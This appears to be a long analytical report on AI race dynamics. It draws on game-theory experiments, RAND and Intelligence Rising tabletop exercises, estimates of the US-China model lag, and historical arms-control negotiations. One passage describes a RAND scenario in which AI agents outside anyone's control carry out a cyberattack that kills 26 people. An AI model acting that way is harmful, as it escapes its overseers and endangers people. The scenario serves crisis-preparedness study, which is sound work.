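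In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, Aghion, Bechtold, Cassar and Herz (2018) made competition between two firms tougher by reducing what they could earn while they were level. Level firms then invested more, because getting ahead had become more attractive. Firms that were behind invested less, especially when time was short, because drawing level had become less rewarding. A pacing agreement that lets the follower catch up should therefore be easier to keep if two equal companies can both earn good profits.

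*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* reports an experiment that adds spillovers, a form of diffusion. Tied players made the most effort, then leaders, then followers. Players who started behind won less often, and races that started level wasted more of the players' potential gains. Breitmoser and colleagues also found that investment was highest when rivals were close. These results give some support to the worry that a more intense race could follow a restriction that uses up the leader's lead, although none of these experiments stopped and restarted a race.

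Players also invested more in the round after they had benefited from a spillover. In Gan's catch-up model, the follower's own research proceeds at the same pace however much it learns from the leader. Better security would deprive a follower of the leader's discoveries and, if AI developers behave like these players, might also discourage its own research. The catch-up time would then rise by more than Gan's formula implies.

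### A race with a safety choice

Patent races leave out the most important choice in AI race models, whether to give up safety for speed. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, gave pairs of players that choice from an even start. In each round, a player could choose Safe development and advance 1 step, or choose Unsafe and advance 1.5 steps with a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so players didn't know when it would end.

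Unsafe choices also raised a player's risk of a setback, which could happen only to a player who won or tied. A player who always chose Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. One who chose it half the time faced half that risk.

The researchers registered their main predictions in advance, and the data supported none of them. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their attitudes to risk, measured with a separate task, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe either.

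Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices that 338 players made after the first round. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had done so in the previous round. In the fullest versions of the analysis, the odds were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high in that case. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65% of the time.

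The effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 26% in an analysis that accounted for first-round choices and by 21% in one that didn't. The p-values, which measure how easily chance alone could produce such a pattern, were 0.048 and 0.113 respectively. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05 from a test they planned beforehand, and this one wasn't planned. But players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again the further ahead they were, so leaders who had got ahead by taking risks did not clearly start taking fewer.

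Even if the effect is real, the rules make it hard to tell why followers took risks. Players who make the same choice move at the same speed, so a player can fall behind only if the rival has chosen Unsafe more often. A follower who switches to Unsafe may fear losing, or may be retaliating for the rival's earlier Unsafe choices.

Simple calculation could also explain it. Suppose that in a ten-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, one player chooses Unsafe six times and the other five. The first player wins and faces a 36% chance of a setback, while the second faces none. A player who expects to lose can therefore collect the higher payments for Unsafe choices without risking a setback.

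Companies and states that are behind in AI differ from the players who were behind in this experiment. A lack of compute or knowledge may keep them behind even if they take little care. Their unsafe systems could also cause a disaster that harms everyone, whether before or after the leader finishes. The experiment made each player's risk private, so it does not test whether fear of a shared catastrophe makes people hold back.

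Other experiments give more support to the idea that followers gamble. In the studies of contests that Fernández Domingos and Han review, people often took greater risks when they were unlikely to win, which fits the reckless follower in Stafford and colleagues' model. They also often took greater risks when more of the reward went to the winner, which fits the race models in which lower stakes lead to more caution. The results also varied with the rules and with whether people had won or lost before.

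Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which higher-earning strategies spread through a population. It has four strategies: always choose Safe, always choose Unsafe, or respond to the rival's last move after starting with either Safe or Unsafe. When earnings strongly influence which strategies spread, the most successful strategy is to always choose Unsafe when risk is low, to start with Unsafe and then respond to the rival when risk is medium, and to start with Safe and then respond when risk is high. But the model fits the players best when earnings have only a two-hundredth of that influence and strategies often change at random. The fit is therefore weak evidence that the players were following the incentives of the race.

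The players' responses to each other are more useful for thinking about pacing. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm will slow down only if it expects its rival to do the same. The players responded in both directions, since a Safe choice by the rival made a switch to Safe more likely. A leader that visibly slows down might therefore prompt some restraint from others, though a company that visibly breaks a limit might also be copied. But the players learned of each other's choices after every round, whereas AI companies can keep a new model secret for months.

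These effects are unlikely to be the same size for governments. Experiments cannot expose players to anything like a catastrophe, and a government decides through ministries and advisers, who may correct some mistakes and introduce others. In the patent races with spillovers, behaviour also moved closer to the theory with practice, in the second half of the sessions, whereas a state racing for superintelligence would have no earlier rounds to learn from.

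### Intelligence Rising

Simulation games lack the controlled comparisons of an experiment, but they involve richer situations and often more experienced players. Intelligence Rising began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and became a more structured tabletop game the next year. It typically has four teams, which play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Its lead facilitators drew their conclusions from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024.

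The companies generally ended up racing each other. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that company teams stressed safety when they spoke to governments but often gave it a low priority in their own decisions. If real companies behave this way, a public promise of restraint is weak evidence of what they do internally, and finding out would require outside evaluators of the kind Amodei proposed.

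International agreements also came up repeatedly in the games, as did difficulty keeping them. Government teams that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI, and Axios adds that the developers had grown more concerned about this over time. This supports one part of the case for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, that some followers would attack. It is less encouraging about deterrence, because in the games that ended this way, the possibility of an attack had not made the leader stop.

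The game pushes players towards a race because every team is trying to develop radically transformative AI. That goal doesn't suit a player who would rather regulate the technology or buy it from someone else. The conclusions also rest on the judgement of three lead facilitators, whom an independent party questioned in a structured way. The facilitators can say that a race "generally" emerged, but not how often a given move by the leader led to a given response.

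### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND runs a different kind of game, in which players advise the US president during a crisis involving artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term has no agreed definition but often means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Players act as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, and a facilitator acts as the national security advisor. A session takes two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who need no preparation.

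Two Moonshots is the exercise closest to the dispute about pacing. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of it. Players first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then learn that a leading American company believes it has already reached AGI and wants government support.

Players disagreed about what to do, largely because they disagreed about the danger. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American AI development or working against China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

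The same two judgements, about the harm from a catastrophe and the value of winning, determine who pauses in Roussel and colleagues' model. People in a simulated crisis argued about the quantities that theorists had chosen, which is mildly reassuring, although some players may have known the theory. Predd and colleagues also found that players wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether a first-mover advantage would last. Without that ability, a leader may race for an advantage that doesn't exist.

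Nobody in these exercises plays China. The scenario for both turns is written beforehand, so a player can recommend an understanding with Beijing but can't find out whether Beijing would accept it or later cheat on it. The exercises therefore provide evidence about how Americans might argue over restraint, but not about how a lagging actor would respond.

Another scenario shows how quickly preferences about a rival can change. In Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack of unknown origin kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players later learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of the game in another *Infinite Potential* report. Players said that an attack by China would be an act of war and would require the United States to prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible,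 they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks.

They could not do both, so they had to find out who was responsible before choosing a response. A mutual limit could face the same problem if monitors found a forbidden system but could not tell whether a government had ordered it or a company had lost control of it. The leader might need to restart its own programme if a government had ordered the system, but help the other side shut it down if a company had lost control.

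RAND's exercises have no score or winning condition. A notetaker records the discussion, and analysts compare notes from different runs to find which questions decisions depended on and which plans or abilities players wished they had. This suits the exercises' purpose, which Girven, a member of the RAND team, describes as preparedness rather than prediction.

Who takes part also matters. According to Smith and colleagues' figures, current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four runs of Robot Insurgency, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. Eleven of the 17 officials were in a single run. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials, but their scenario was about criminals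 misusing an AI model, so they offer little evidence about races.

Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds. RAND plans to look for trends once it has enough runs of the same scenario. It could then check whether officials are more willing than analysts to trade part of a lead for an agreement, and whether their answer changes when they play the country that is behind.

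## Measurements of who leads and by how much

Gan's models of a pause start from a six-month American lead, the middle of the AI Futures Project's range. Estimates published in autumn 2026 range from two to nine months. In October, Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's former national security adviser, said at Harvard that the United States was about six months ahead of China, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Four days later, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) quoted Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, as putting the gap at two to three months, or about one generation of models. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, considers Chinese models broadly comparable with the best foreign ones in basic capabilities.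 In late November, Ahmed warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, as export controls and a crackdown on distillation put pressure on Chinese laboratories.

Sullivan and Zhang gave their own judgement. Most of the estimates with a published method are a few months older, and they also differ from one another, partly because they use different units.

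### Gaps in per cent

Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, measures the AI performance gap between the US and China as a percentage. China Daily reported that the gap was 15% early in 2026 and 9% in May, then fell to about 3% after DeepSeek released a new model in September. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives the June figure as 6%.

The percentage gap between two models depends heavily on how hard the tests are. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On problems from a mathematics contest, DeepSeek's model scored 97% and OpenAI's 100%, so DeepSeek's score was 3% lower. On PortBench, in which models rewrite software in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%, so DeepSeek's score was 44% lower. No model can score more than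 100%, so on easy tests the measured gap shrinks even if the leader is improving as fast as the follower.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. Such leaderboards convert votes into ratings, as chess federations do with game results, and only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. If the top ratings are around 1,500, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, and the higher-rated model should win about 56% of the votes. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave the difference at 40 points but reduce the percentage lead to 1.6%. The votes also measure which answers people prefer, which may be weak evidence of who could automate AI research first.

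### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams in which students answer questions of different difficulty. Here the models are the students. The expected score of a model on a test is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and a is how sharply scores on the test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If a test has a difficulty of 150 and a is 0.1, a model at 157 scores 67% and a model at 162 scores 77%. Epoch's computers look for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores at once. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch fixes it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, 130 points and GPT-5, from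 2025, 150 points.

The blogger scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that this method has two advantages over an average of scores. Models don't all have to take the same tests, and a good result on a hard test counts for more than one on a test that every model passes. The drawback is that the method assumes a single number can describe a model, so a model that is excellent at programming and poor at hacking gets a score somewhere in between.

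### From points to months

Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models (those that anyone can download and run) were on average 8 points below the frontier. At that rate, 8 points is about 7 months of progress, but Epoch reports an average lag of 4 months for the same models over the same period.

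Most of the difference comes from how Epoch defines catching up. Scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculates the index many times with randomly resampled test results. If the open model beats an older frontier model in at least 5% of these recalculations, Epoch counts it as having plausibly caught up. When Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the frontier model's, the average lag rose to 6 months.

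The remaining month or so probably arises because the frontier moves in steps, while dividing by 14 assumes it rises steadily. On 28 May 2026, the best open model was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 151.6 points in the scores Epoch used then. The frontier passed that level on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro with 153.5, so the strict lag was 6.3 months. A steadily rising frontier would have passed 151.6 some weeks before Google's release, which makes the lag longer. Under the lenient rule, Kimi K2.6 might count as level with GPT-5.2 Pro, which had 154.2. The frontier passed GPT-5.2 Pro on 5 February 2026, so the lag would be 3.7 months.

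All these figures are raw leads. A leader that wants to be sure of staying ahead should plan with the lenient figure, since it allows for the chance that the follower is more capable than its score indicates.

The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Before reasoning models, the frontier rose by 6 points a year, so a follower seven months behind was 3.5 points short. At 14 points a year, the same lag puts it 8 points short.

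METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In November 2026 METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The lag between two models on this trend is 3.6 months multiplied by the number of doublings between them. If the leader's model has a time horizon of 16 hours and the follower's has one of 4 hours, the follower is two doublings, or about 7 months, behind. The tasks are mostly in software, so the lag applies to software.

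### Estimates for China

Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025. For each day in that period, it took the best Chinese score and counted the days since the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, and never fell below four months. This comparison overlaps a good deal with Epoch's comparison of open and closed models, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American models are closed.

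In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest American models at building web pages. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the release unsettled American policymakers who had taken comfort in estimates that the US led by 6 to 12 months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But in *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz thought the model was at least four months behind and probably six.

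The choice of index accounts for much of this dispute. By scaling01's calculation, Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the index of Artificial Analysis, a testing company, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of agent tests and fairly short programming problems, which Chinese models do well on. For this reason, scaling01 considers it a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general capability.

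| Estimate | Date | Method | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | ECI, best model of each country | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Stanford AI Index | 2026 | Votes between pairs of answers | 2.7% |
| CAISI, for DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | 16 tests, some of them private | About 8 months |
| scaling01, for Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
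| scaling01, for Kimi K3 | July 2026 | ECI, from early results | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | After September 2026 | Percentage of performance | About 3% |
| Sullivan | October 2026 | Judgement | About 6 months |
| Zhang | October 2026 | Judgement | 2 to 3 months |

### Irregular releases

Companies release a major model every few months, so the measured lag changes abruptly. In Epoch's scores from September 2026, the best Chinese model on 15 July was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, with 153.6 points. The American frontier had passed that level 7.1 months earlier. Kimi K3 came out the next day with 157.3 points, and the lag fell to 4.4 months. No Chinese model in Epoch's data beat Kimi K3 during the rest of the summer, so the lag grew by a day every day and reached 5.9 months by 1 September.

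Measurements taken on the day of a big Chinese release show a small gap, and headlines tend to come on those days. Fitting a trend line through many releases smooths out the jumps these releases cause, and scaling01 used this method to estimate a gap of about six months for Kimi K3. But a trend line is slow to show a real change of pace.

### Tuning to public tests

Developers can train models on problems that resemble public tests, and the scores then overstate what the models can do elsewhere. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI added tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported, including the non-public PortBench, and found that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. Epoch also points to evidence that open-weight models do worse on private tests, so its own estimate of the lag may be too short.

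The choice of tests affects the measured gap between models even when nobody has trained on the tests. Moonshot published 35 results for Kimi K3, which beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agents, and none tested hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the British and American government institutes, found that Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models at hacking. Given 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, the best American models could turn about half into full control of the program, while Kimi K3 couldn't do so with any. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 did complete the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so a model that is well behind can still be dangerous.

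### Evaluators with a national interest

CAISI chose its tests for V4 Pro before it saw the results, and it reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. Both facts weigh against the suspicion that it favours tests on which Chinese models do badly. One might suspect this because CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also runs the chip export controls, and because CAISI reported in an earlier evaluation that DeepSeek's models lagged American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption.

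Epoch scored V4 Pro at 149.2 points, just below GPT-5's 150. That puts V4 Pro 8.5 months behind the frontier under a strict comparison, or 6.5 months if scores within a point count as equal, so CAISI's figure looks about right for that model. The figure seems too high for China as a whole, because Epoch scored Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, at 151, only five months behind the frontier. CAISI described V4 Pro only as the best Chinese model it had evaluated.

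National interest can push an estimate of the lead in either direction. An American official who wants to show that export controls work would like the lead to be large, while one who wants more money for AI would like it to be small. The Chinese state, which owns China Daily, also has reasons to prefer either result, since a small gap helps Chinese companies win customers but gives Washington a reason to tighten the controls.

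### Distillation

Distillation can distort a measured lead because a model trained on a stronger model's answers may imitate them well on familiar kinds of question but do worse on new ones. Mowshowitz suspects this of Kimi K3, which he thinks is partly distilled and does better on tests than in practice.

The larger problem is that a score doesn't show where a capability came from. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) distinguishes what Chinese companies achieve with domestic compute, talent and data from what they derive from the United States, for example through distillation, smuggled chips or espionage. The distinction matters because, in Gan's model, a follower that relies less on copying catches up sooner once the leader stops.

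Anthropic has traced distillation to Chinese laboratories several times, scaling01 notes, but nobody outside the companies knows how much the laboratories gained from it. Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025. Distillation could explain that, but so could tuning to the tests, or the fact that it is easier to follow than to lead. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) objects that distillation is a widely accepted industry technique that American laboratories have recast as theft.

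### Models the public hasn't seen

All these measurements use released models. Anthropic's employees could use Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Based on Anthropic's own results, scaling01 estimates that the model would score about 161 on the ECI. The first public model in Epoch's data to score that high was GPT-5.5 Pro, on 23 April, so someone tracking only released models would have seen the frontier reach that level about two months late.

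The raw American lead depends on when a US model first passed the follower's level. OpenAI released a model better than Kimi K3 on 5 March, so counting Mythos from February lengthens the lead by only nine days, not by those two months. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a comment on the GreaterWrong forum, adds more time for Mythos, putting the gap at under two months by release dates and about six months when Mythos is included.

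Release dates misstate the lead if one country's companies hold back finished models for longer than the other's. If American companies wait three months and Chinese companies one, release dates understate the American lead by two months. If both wait equally long, the delays cancel out. American laboratories test for safety more thoroughly, which scaling01 thinks could make the true lead about a month longer than release dates suggest. A restriction on release would lengthen the American wait and shrink the measured gap, even if the real gap stayed the same.

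### Compute, chips, adoption and military use

The American lead is much larger in compute than in models. The United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, according to an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security. That ratio is about five to one, while Parrack's is nine to one. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, these ratios amount to a lead of 14 to 19 months. China's deficit is growing, according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), which attributes it to export controls.

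If a country is at least 14 months behind in compute but perhaps only six months behind in models, it must be getting more out of each chip, copying a lot, or concentrating its chips on a few strong models. An American pause would reduce only the gains from copying.

DeepSeek V4 gives mixed evidence about China's position in chips. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek designed the model to run on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, but that American officials assert DeepSeek trained it on smuggled Nvidia chips. If the officials are right, China can already run some of its best models on domestic chips but still relies on American-designed ones to train them.

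China may be ahead in some respects in adoption. According to USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), American laboratories have concentrated on expensive frontier models, while China has organised its effort around open models and rapid use across the economy. In the 30 days to early October, a DeepSeek model was the most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, and another Chinese model came third. But OpenRouter's figures exclude people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, so they reflect the choices of cost-conscious developers more than worldwide use.

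The indexes don't measure military use. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that China's armed forces and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defence, but this doesn't show how well they use it. The hacking tests come closest to measuring what one state could do to another, and they showed a clearer American lead than the general indexes did. Even so, an army could gain more from putting a weaker model into service than from having a better one it doesn't use.

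### Rules that depend on knowing the lead

Applying Amodei's principle that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows requires knowing how large the lead is. If the raw lead is two to eight months, and catching up takes one to two times that long depending on diffusion, the United States could stop for 2 to 16 months before China drew level. A one-year pause might use three-quarters of the available time or be six times as long as the available time.

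More tests of current models would narrow the first range but not the second. Trend lines don't settle the second range either, because they assume that American companies will keep releasing models for others to learn from. According to scaling01, they imply that Chinese models will match Mythos Preview's score in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. The crackdown on distillation may be more informative. If the gap does grow to nine months, as Ahmed warns it might, Chinese progress probably relied heavily on American help. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of the crackdown from that of the chip controls.

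A government could slow down without predicting the catch-up time, by watching the gap and speeding up again if it became too small. It would need to measure the gap in points, because the raw lead in months would not show the follower catching up. Suppose both countries have been advancing by 14 points a year and the leader stops when it is 7 points ahead, a raw lead of six months. Three months later, the follower has closed half the gap and reached the level the leader was at three months before the pause. The leader was at that level six months ago, so the raw lead is still six months. It stays at six months until the follower draws level.

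Jumps are also a problem for a rule set in points. Kimi K3 raised the best Chinese score by 3.8 points in a day. A leader that wants to stay at least 3 points ahead, even after another jump of that size, has to speed up again when the gap falls to about 7 points. Just before Kimi K3 the gap was 8.9 points, so the leader could have given up about 2 points, or less than two months of progress at the usual rate. Afterwards the gap was 5.2 points, and this rule would not have allowed any slowing.

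Inspectors who could see unreleased Chinese models would reduce the need for such a margin, but Emery-Xu and colleagues found that knowing more precisely where both sides stand can also make them race harder. Choosing a narrower measure is another way to gain room. If the danger of falling behind is that a rival could disable the other side's infrastructure, the rule should track hacking ability, and Kimi K3's success at web design would be no reason to speed up.

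## Arms agreements between stronger and weaker powers

Scott Bessent expects Beijing to discuss limits on AI because the United States is ahead. Governments have negotiated over other weapons from unequal positions for more than a century, and historians can now read much of what those governments said in private. The table outlines seven such negotiations.

| Negotiation | Who led | Who proposed the limit | What it covered | How anyone would check | What happened to the gap |
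|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague Conference, 1899 | France, in field guns | Russia | Army size, budgets and new weapons (not agreed) | No system | Rivals caught up in about ten years |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Britain, with the United States set to overtake it | United States | Battleships and aircraft carriers | Reports on ships that were hard to hide | Fixed in battleships but not in cruisers, until Japan left |
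| Baruch Plan, 1946 | United States | United States | All dangerous nuclear work (not agreed) | International ownership and inspection | The Soviet Union had a bomb by 1949 |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | United States | India suggested a halt in 1954 | Nuclear tests, except underground | Detection from abroad | The leaders kept testing underground |
| SALT I, 1972 | United States, in warheads | United States | Missile launchers and missile defences | Satellites | The Soviet Union matched the American technology |
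| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Probably the United States | Britain | All biological weapons | No system | The Soviet Union pulled ahead in secret |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1996 | The five established nuclear powers | India and the United States, among others | All nuclear explosions | A worldwide network of sensors | India and Pakistan tested in 1998 |

### Russia and the quick-firing gun

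In 1897 France began to mass-produce a field gun that stayed in place when it fired. Older guns jumped backwards, so their crews had to aim again after every shot. Prototypes of the French gun fired up to 22 rounds a minute. Germany had just committed to a model that fired five to nine, and Russia's guns fired one.

Russia's war minister, Aleksey Kuropatkin, told Tsar Nicholas II in February 1898 that buying quick-firing guns would cost 130 million roubles. Russia was already spending large sums on its navy and East Asia, and was finding it harder to borrow. *The field artillery revolution and the European military balance, 1890-1914* (Stevenson, 2018) reconstructs Kuropatkin's solution, a deal with Russia's rival, Austria-Hungary. For ten years neither country would renew its artillery, and both would ban field guns that fired more than three rounds a minute.

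This would have frozen the balance between two followers while France and Germany moved ahead. The foreign minister, Mikhail Muraviev, saw this problem and also doubted that anyone could stop an innovation from spreading. He preferred limits on soldiers and budgets, which would be easier to monitor and would suit Russia, since it was behind in guns but had more soldiers. Russia had more than a million in peacetime, against 589,000 in France and 585,000 in Germany, according to an official Russian article reprinted in Econlib's *The Czar and Disarmament*. Russia invited the other powers to a conference at The Hague to discuss, among other things, a freeze on the size of armies.

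Hardly any government at the 1899 Hague conference wanted arms limits. French leaders feared that Russia, their ally, would deprive them of their new quick-firing gun and a chance to reconquer Alsace-Lorraine. The German delegates became notorious for opposing limits in public, but the Austrians, British, Americans and French privately agreed with them. Russia's programme for the conference proposed a ban on "new firearms of whatever kind", though by Stevenson's account quick-firing guns were not on the agenda. Russia had by then decided to buy such guns itself and did not press the issue. The ICRC's text of the final act shows that the delegates did prohibit expanding bullets, gas shells and the dropping of explosives from balloons, but these bans did not affect France's lead in quick-firing guns.

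Historians still disagree about Russia's motives. According to EBSCO's account, the finance minister wanted a ten-year pause to bring the leading military states down to Russia's level, while Tsar Nicholas may have been more idealistic. Nicholas had met and been reading Ivan Bloch, who argued that war was becoming impossibly destructive. Stevenson adds that the foreign ministry hoped a peaceful reputation would make it easier to expand in East Asia. Kuropatkin was clearly concerned first with the cost. These motives can all be genuine, since different people held them.

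No agreement limited new guns, and France's advantage over Germany lasted about a decade, until Germany finished replacing its guns in 1908. Russia's new gun fired only ten rounds a minute and often broke down, and its army was still completing the change after 1911. The race then moved to heavy guns and howitzers, where Germany led. This happened without a treaty, because armies had finished buying one kind of gun and wanted the next. So when competition shifts after an agreement, the agreement isn't always the cause.

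### Ratios at sea

In 1921 Britain still had the strongest navy, but the United States could afford to overtake it. According to the U.S. Navy, Woodrow Wilson's 1919 proposal would have added more than 50 major ships and taken the American fleet past the British one. At a conference in Washington, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that the naval powers stop building battleships, scrap many of those they had and fix their fleets at a ratio of 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan.

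The United States gave up less than it seemed to. Senators were already trying to cut the money for new ships, so many of the ships Hughes offered to give up might never have been completed. The threat to build them was still useful. The historian Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, reports that President Warren Harding planned to talk sweetly at first and, if the others refused, to tell them "God damn you, it's a race!"

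Japan wanted 70% of the American tonnage and accepted 60%. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen most of their island bases in the western Pacific. An American fleet sent to fight Japan would then be far from anywhere it could refuel and repair. This gave Japan naval dominance near home despite its smaller fleet, as The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* points out. Hughes thought Congress would never pay to strengthen those bases anyway. The Americans had an unusual advantage in the talks because their codebreakers were reading Japan's cables and could confirm what Tokyo needed to accept 60%.

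The negotiators cared more about the ratio than about the number of ships. When Japan insisted on keeping a new battleship, the *Mutsu*, its rivals were allowed new ships to compensate. The treaty let the United States finish two battleships of the *West Virginia* class while scrapping two older ones, and let Britain build two of up to 35,000 tons each, according to the text published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1924). The countries had to tell each other when they began a replacement ship and how large it would be. They needed no inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and was very hard to hide.

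The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 worked for battleships. Governments scrapped the ships they had promised to scrap and cut naval budgets. But the treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns without limiting how many a country could build, and navies began building cruisers close to those maximums. Britain laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage as the United States and Japan combined, and a 1927 conference in Geneva broke down over the number and size of cruisers each country could have.

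In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan extended the limits to cruisers. Japan would get little more than 60% of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, but the United States would not finish its last ones until 1938, so Japan's ratio would reach 72% in 1935. This let each government tell its admirals that they had won. It didn't satisfy the Japanese navy's hardliners, who had wanted a lasting 70%. The prime minister who had pushed the treaty through was shot and later died of his wounds. The hardliners then drove supporters of the treaties out of influential posts.

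Japan demanded parity at the next conference, and its delegates walked out in January 1936 when the others refused. Dingman thinks the ratios had by then become measures of national status, which made a permanent 60% ratio humiliating. Leaders in the 1920s had also believed that cutting arms spending would bring prosperity, but in the 1930s government spending, even on warships, seemed to revive the economy.

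Japan, the weaker power, probably lost more than the United States when the limits ended. Its pro-treaty prime minister had warned in 1930 that Japan could not win an arms race, and by the time the limits ended, Franklin Roosevelt's government was already planning more than a hundred new ships. Some Japanese historians later argued that Japan had grown stronger relative to its rivals while the limits lasted. The American naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison thought the treaties had weakened the United States, and blamed them for leaving Guam and the Philippines undefended. More recent historians think the treaties also helped the United States, because admirals who could not build bases or battleships put more thought into the aircraft carriers and long-range submarines that helped them win the Pacific war.

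### Who gives up what first

Hughes could offer a ratio because several countries had battleships. In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, so any ratio would have recognised its monopoly, and the negotiators had to decide how to end it.

An American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority own all nuclear operations with military uses. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that, if the agreement collapsed, no country would start with a large advantage. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan at the United Nations, toughened this proposal. He wanted guaranteed punishment for violations, which no country could veto, and an early survey of the world's uranium.

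The order of the steps was the main problem for the Soviet Union. In the speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch offered to stop making bombs and dispose of existing ones only once an adequate system of control was in "effective operation" and punishments were in place. The Soviet Union would therefore have revealed its uranium and facilities while the United States kept its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have abandoned the process halfway through with little loss.

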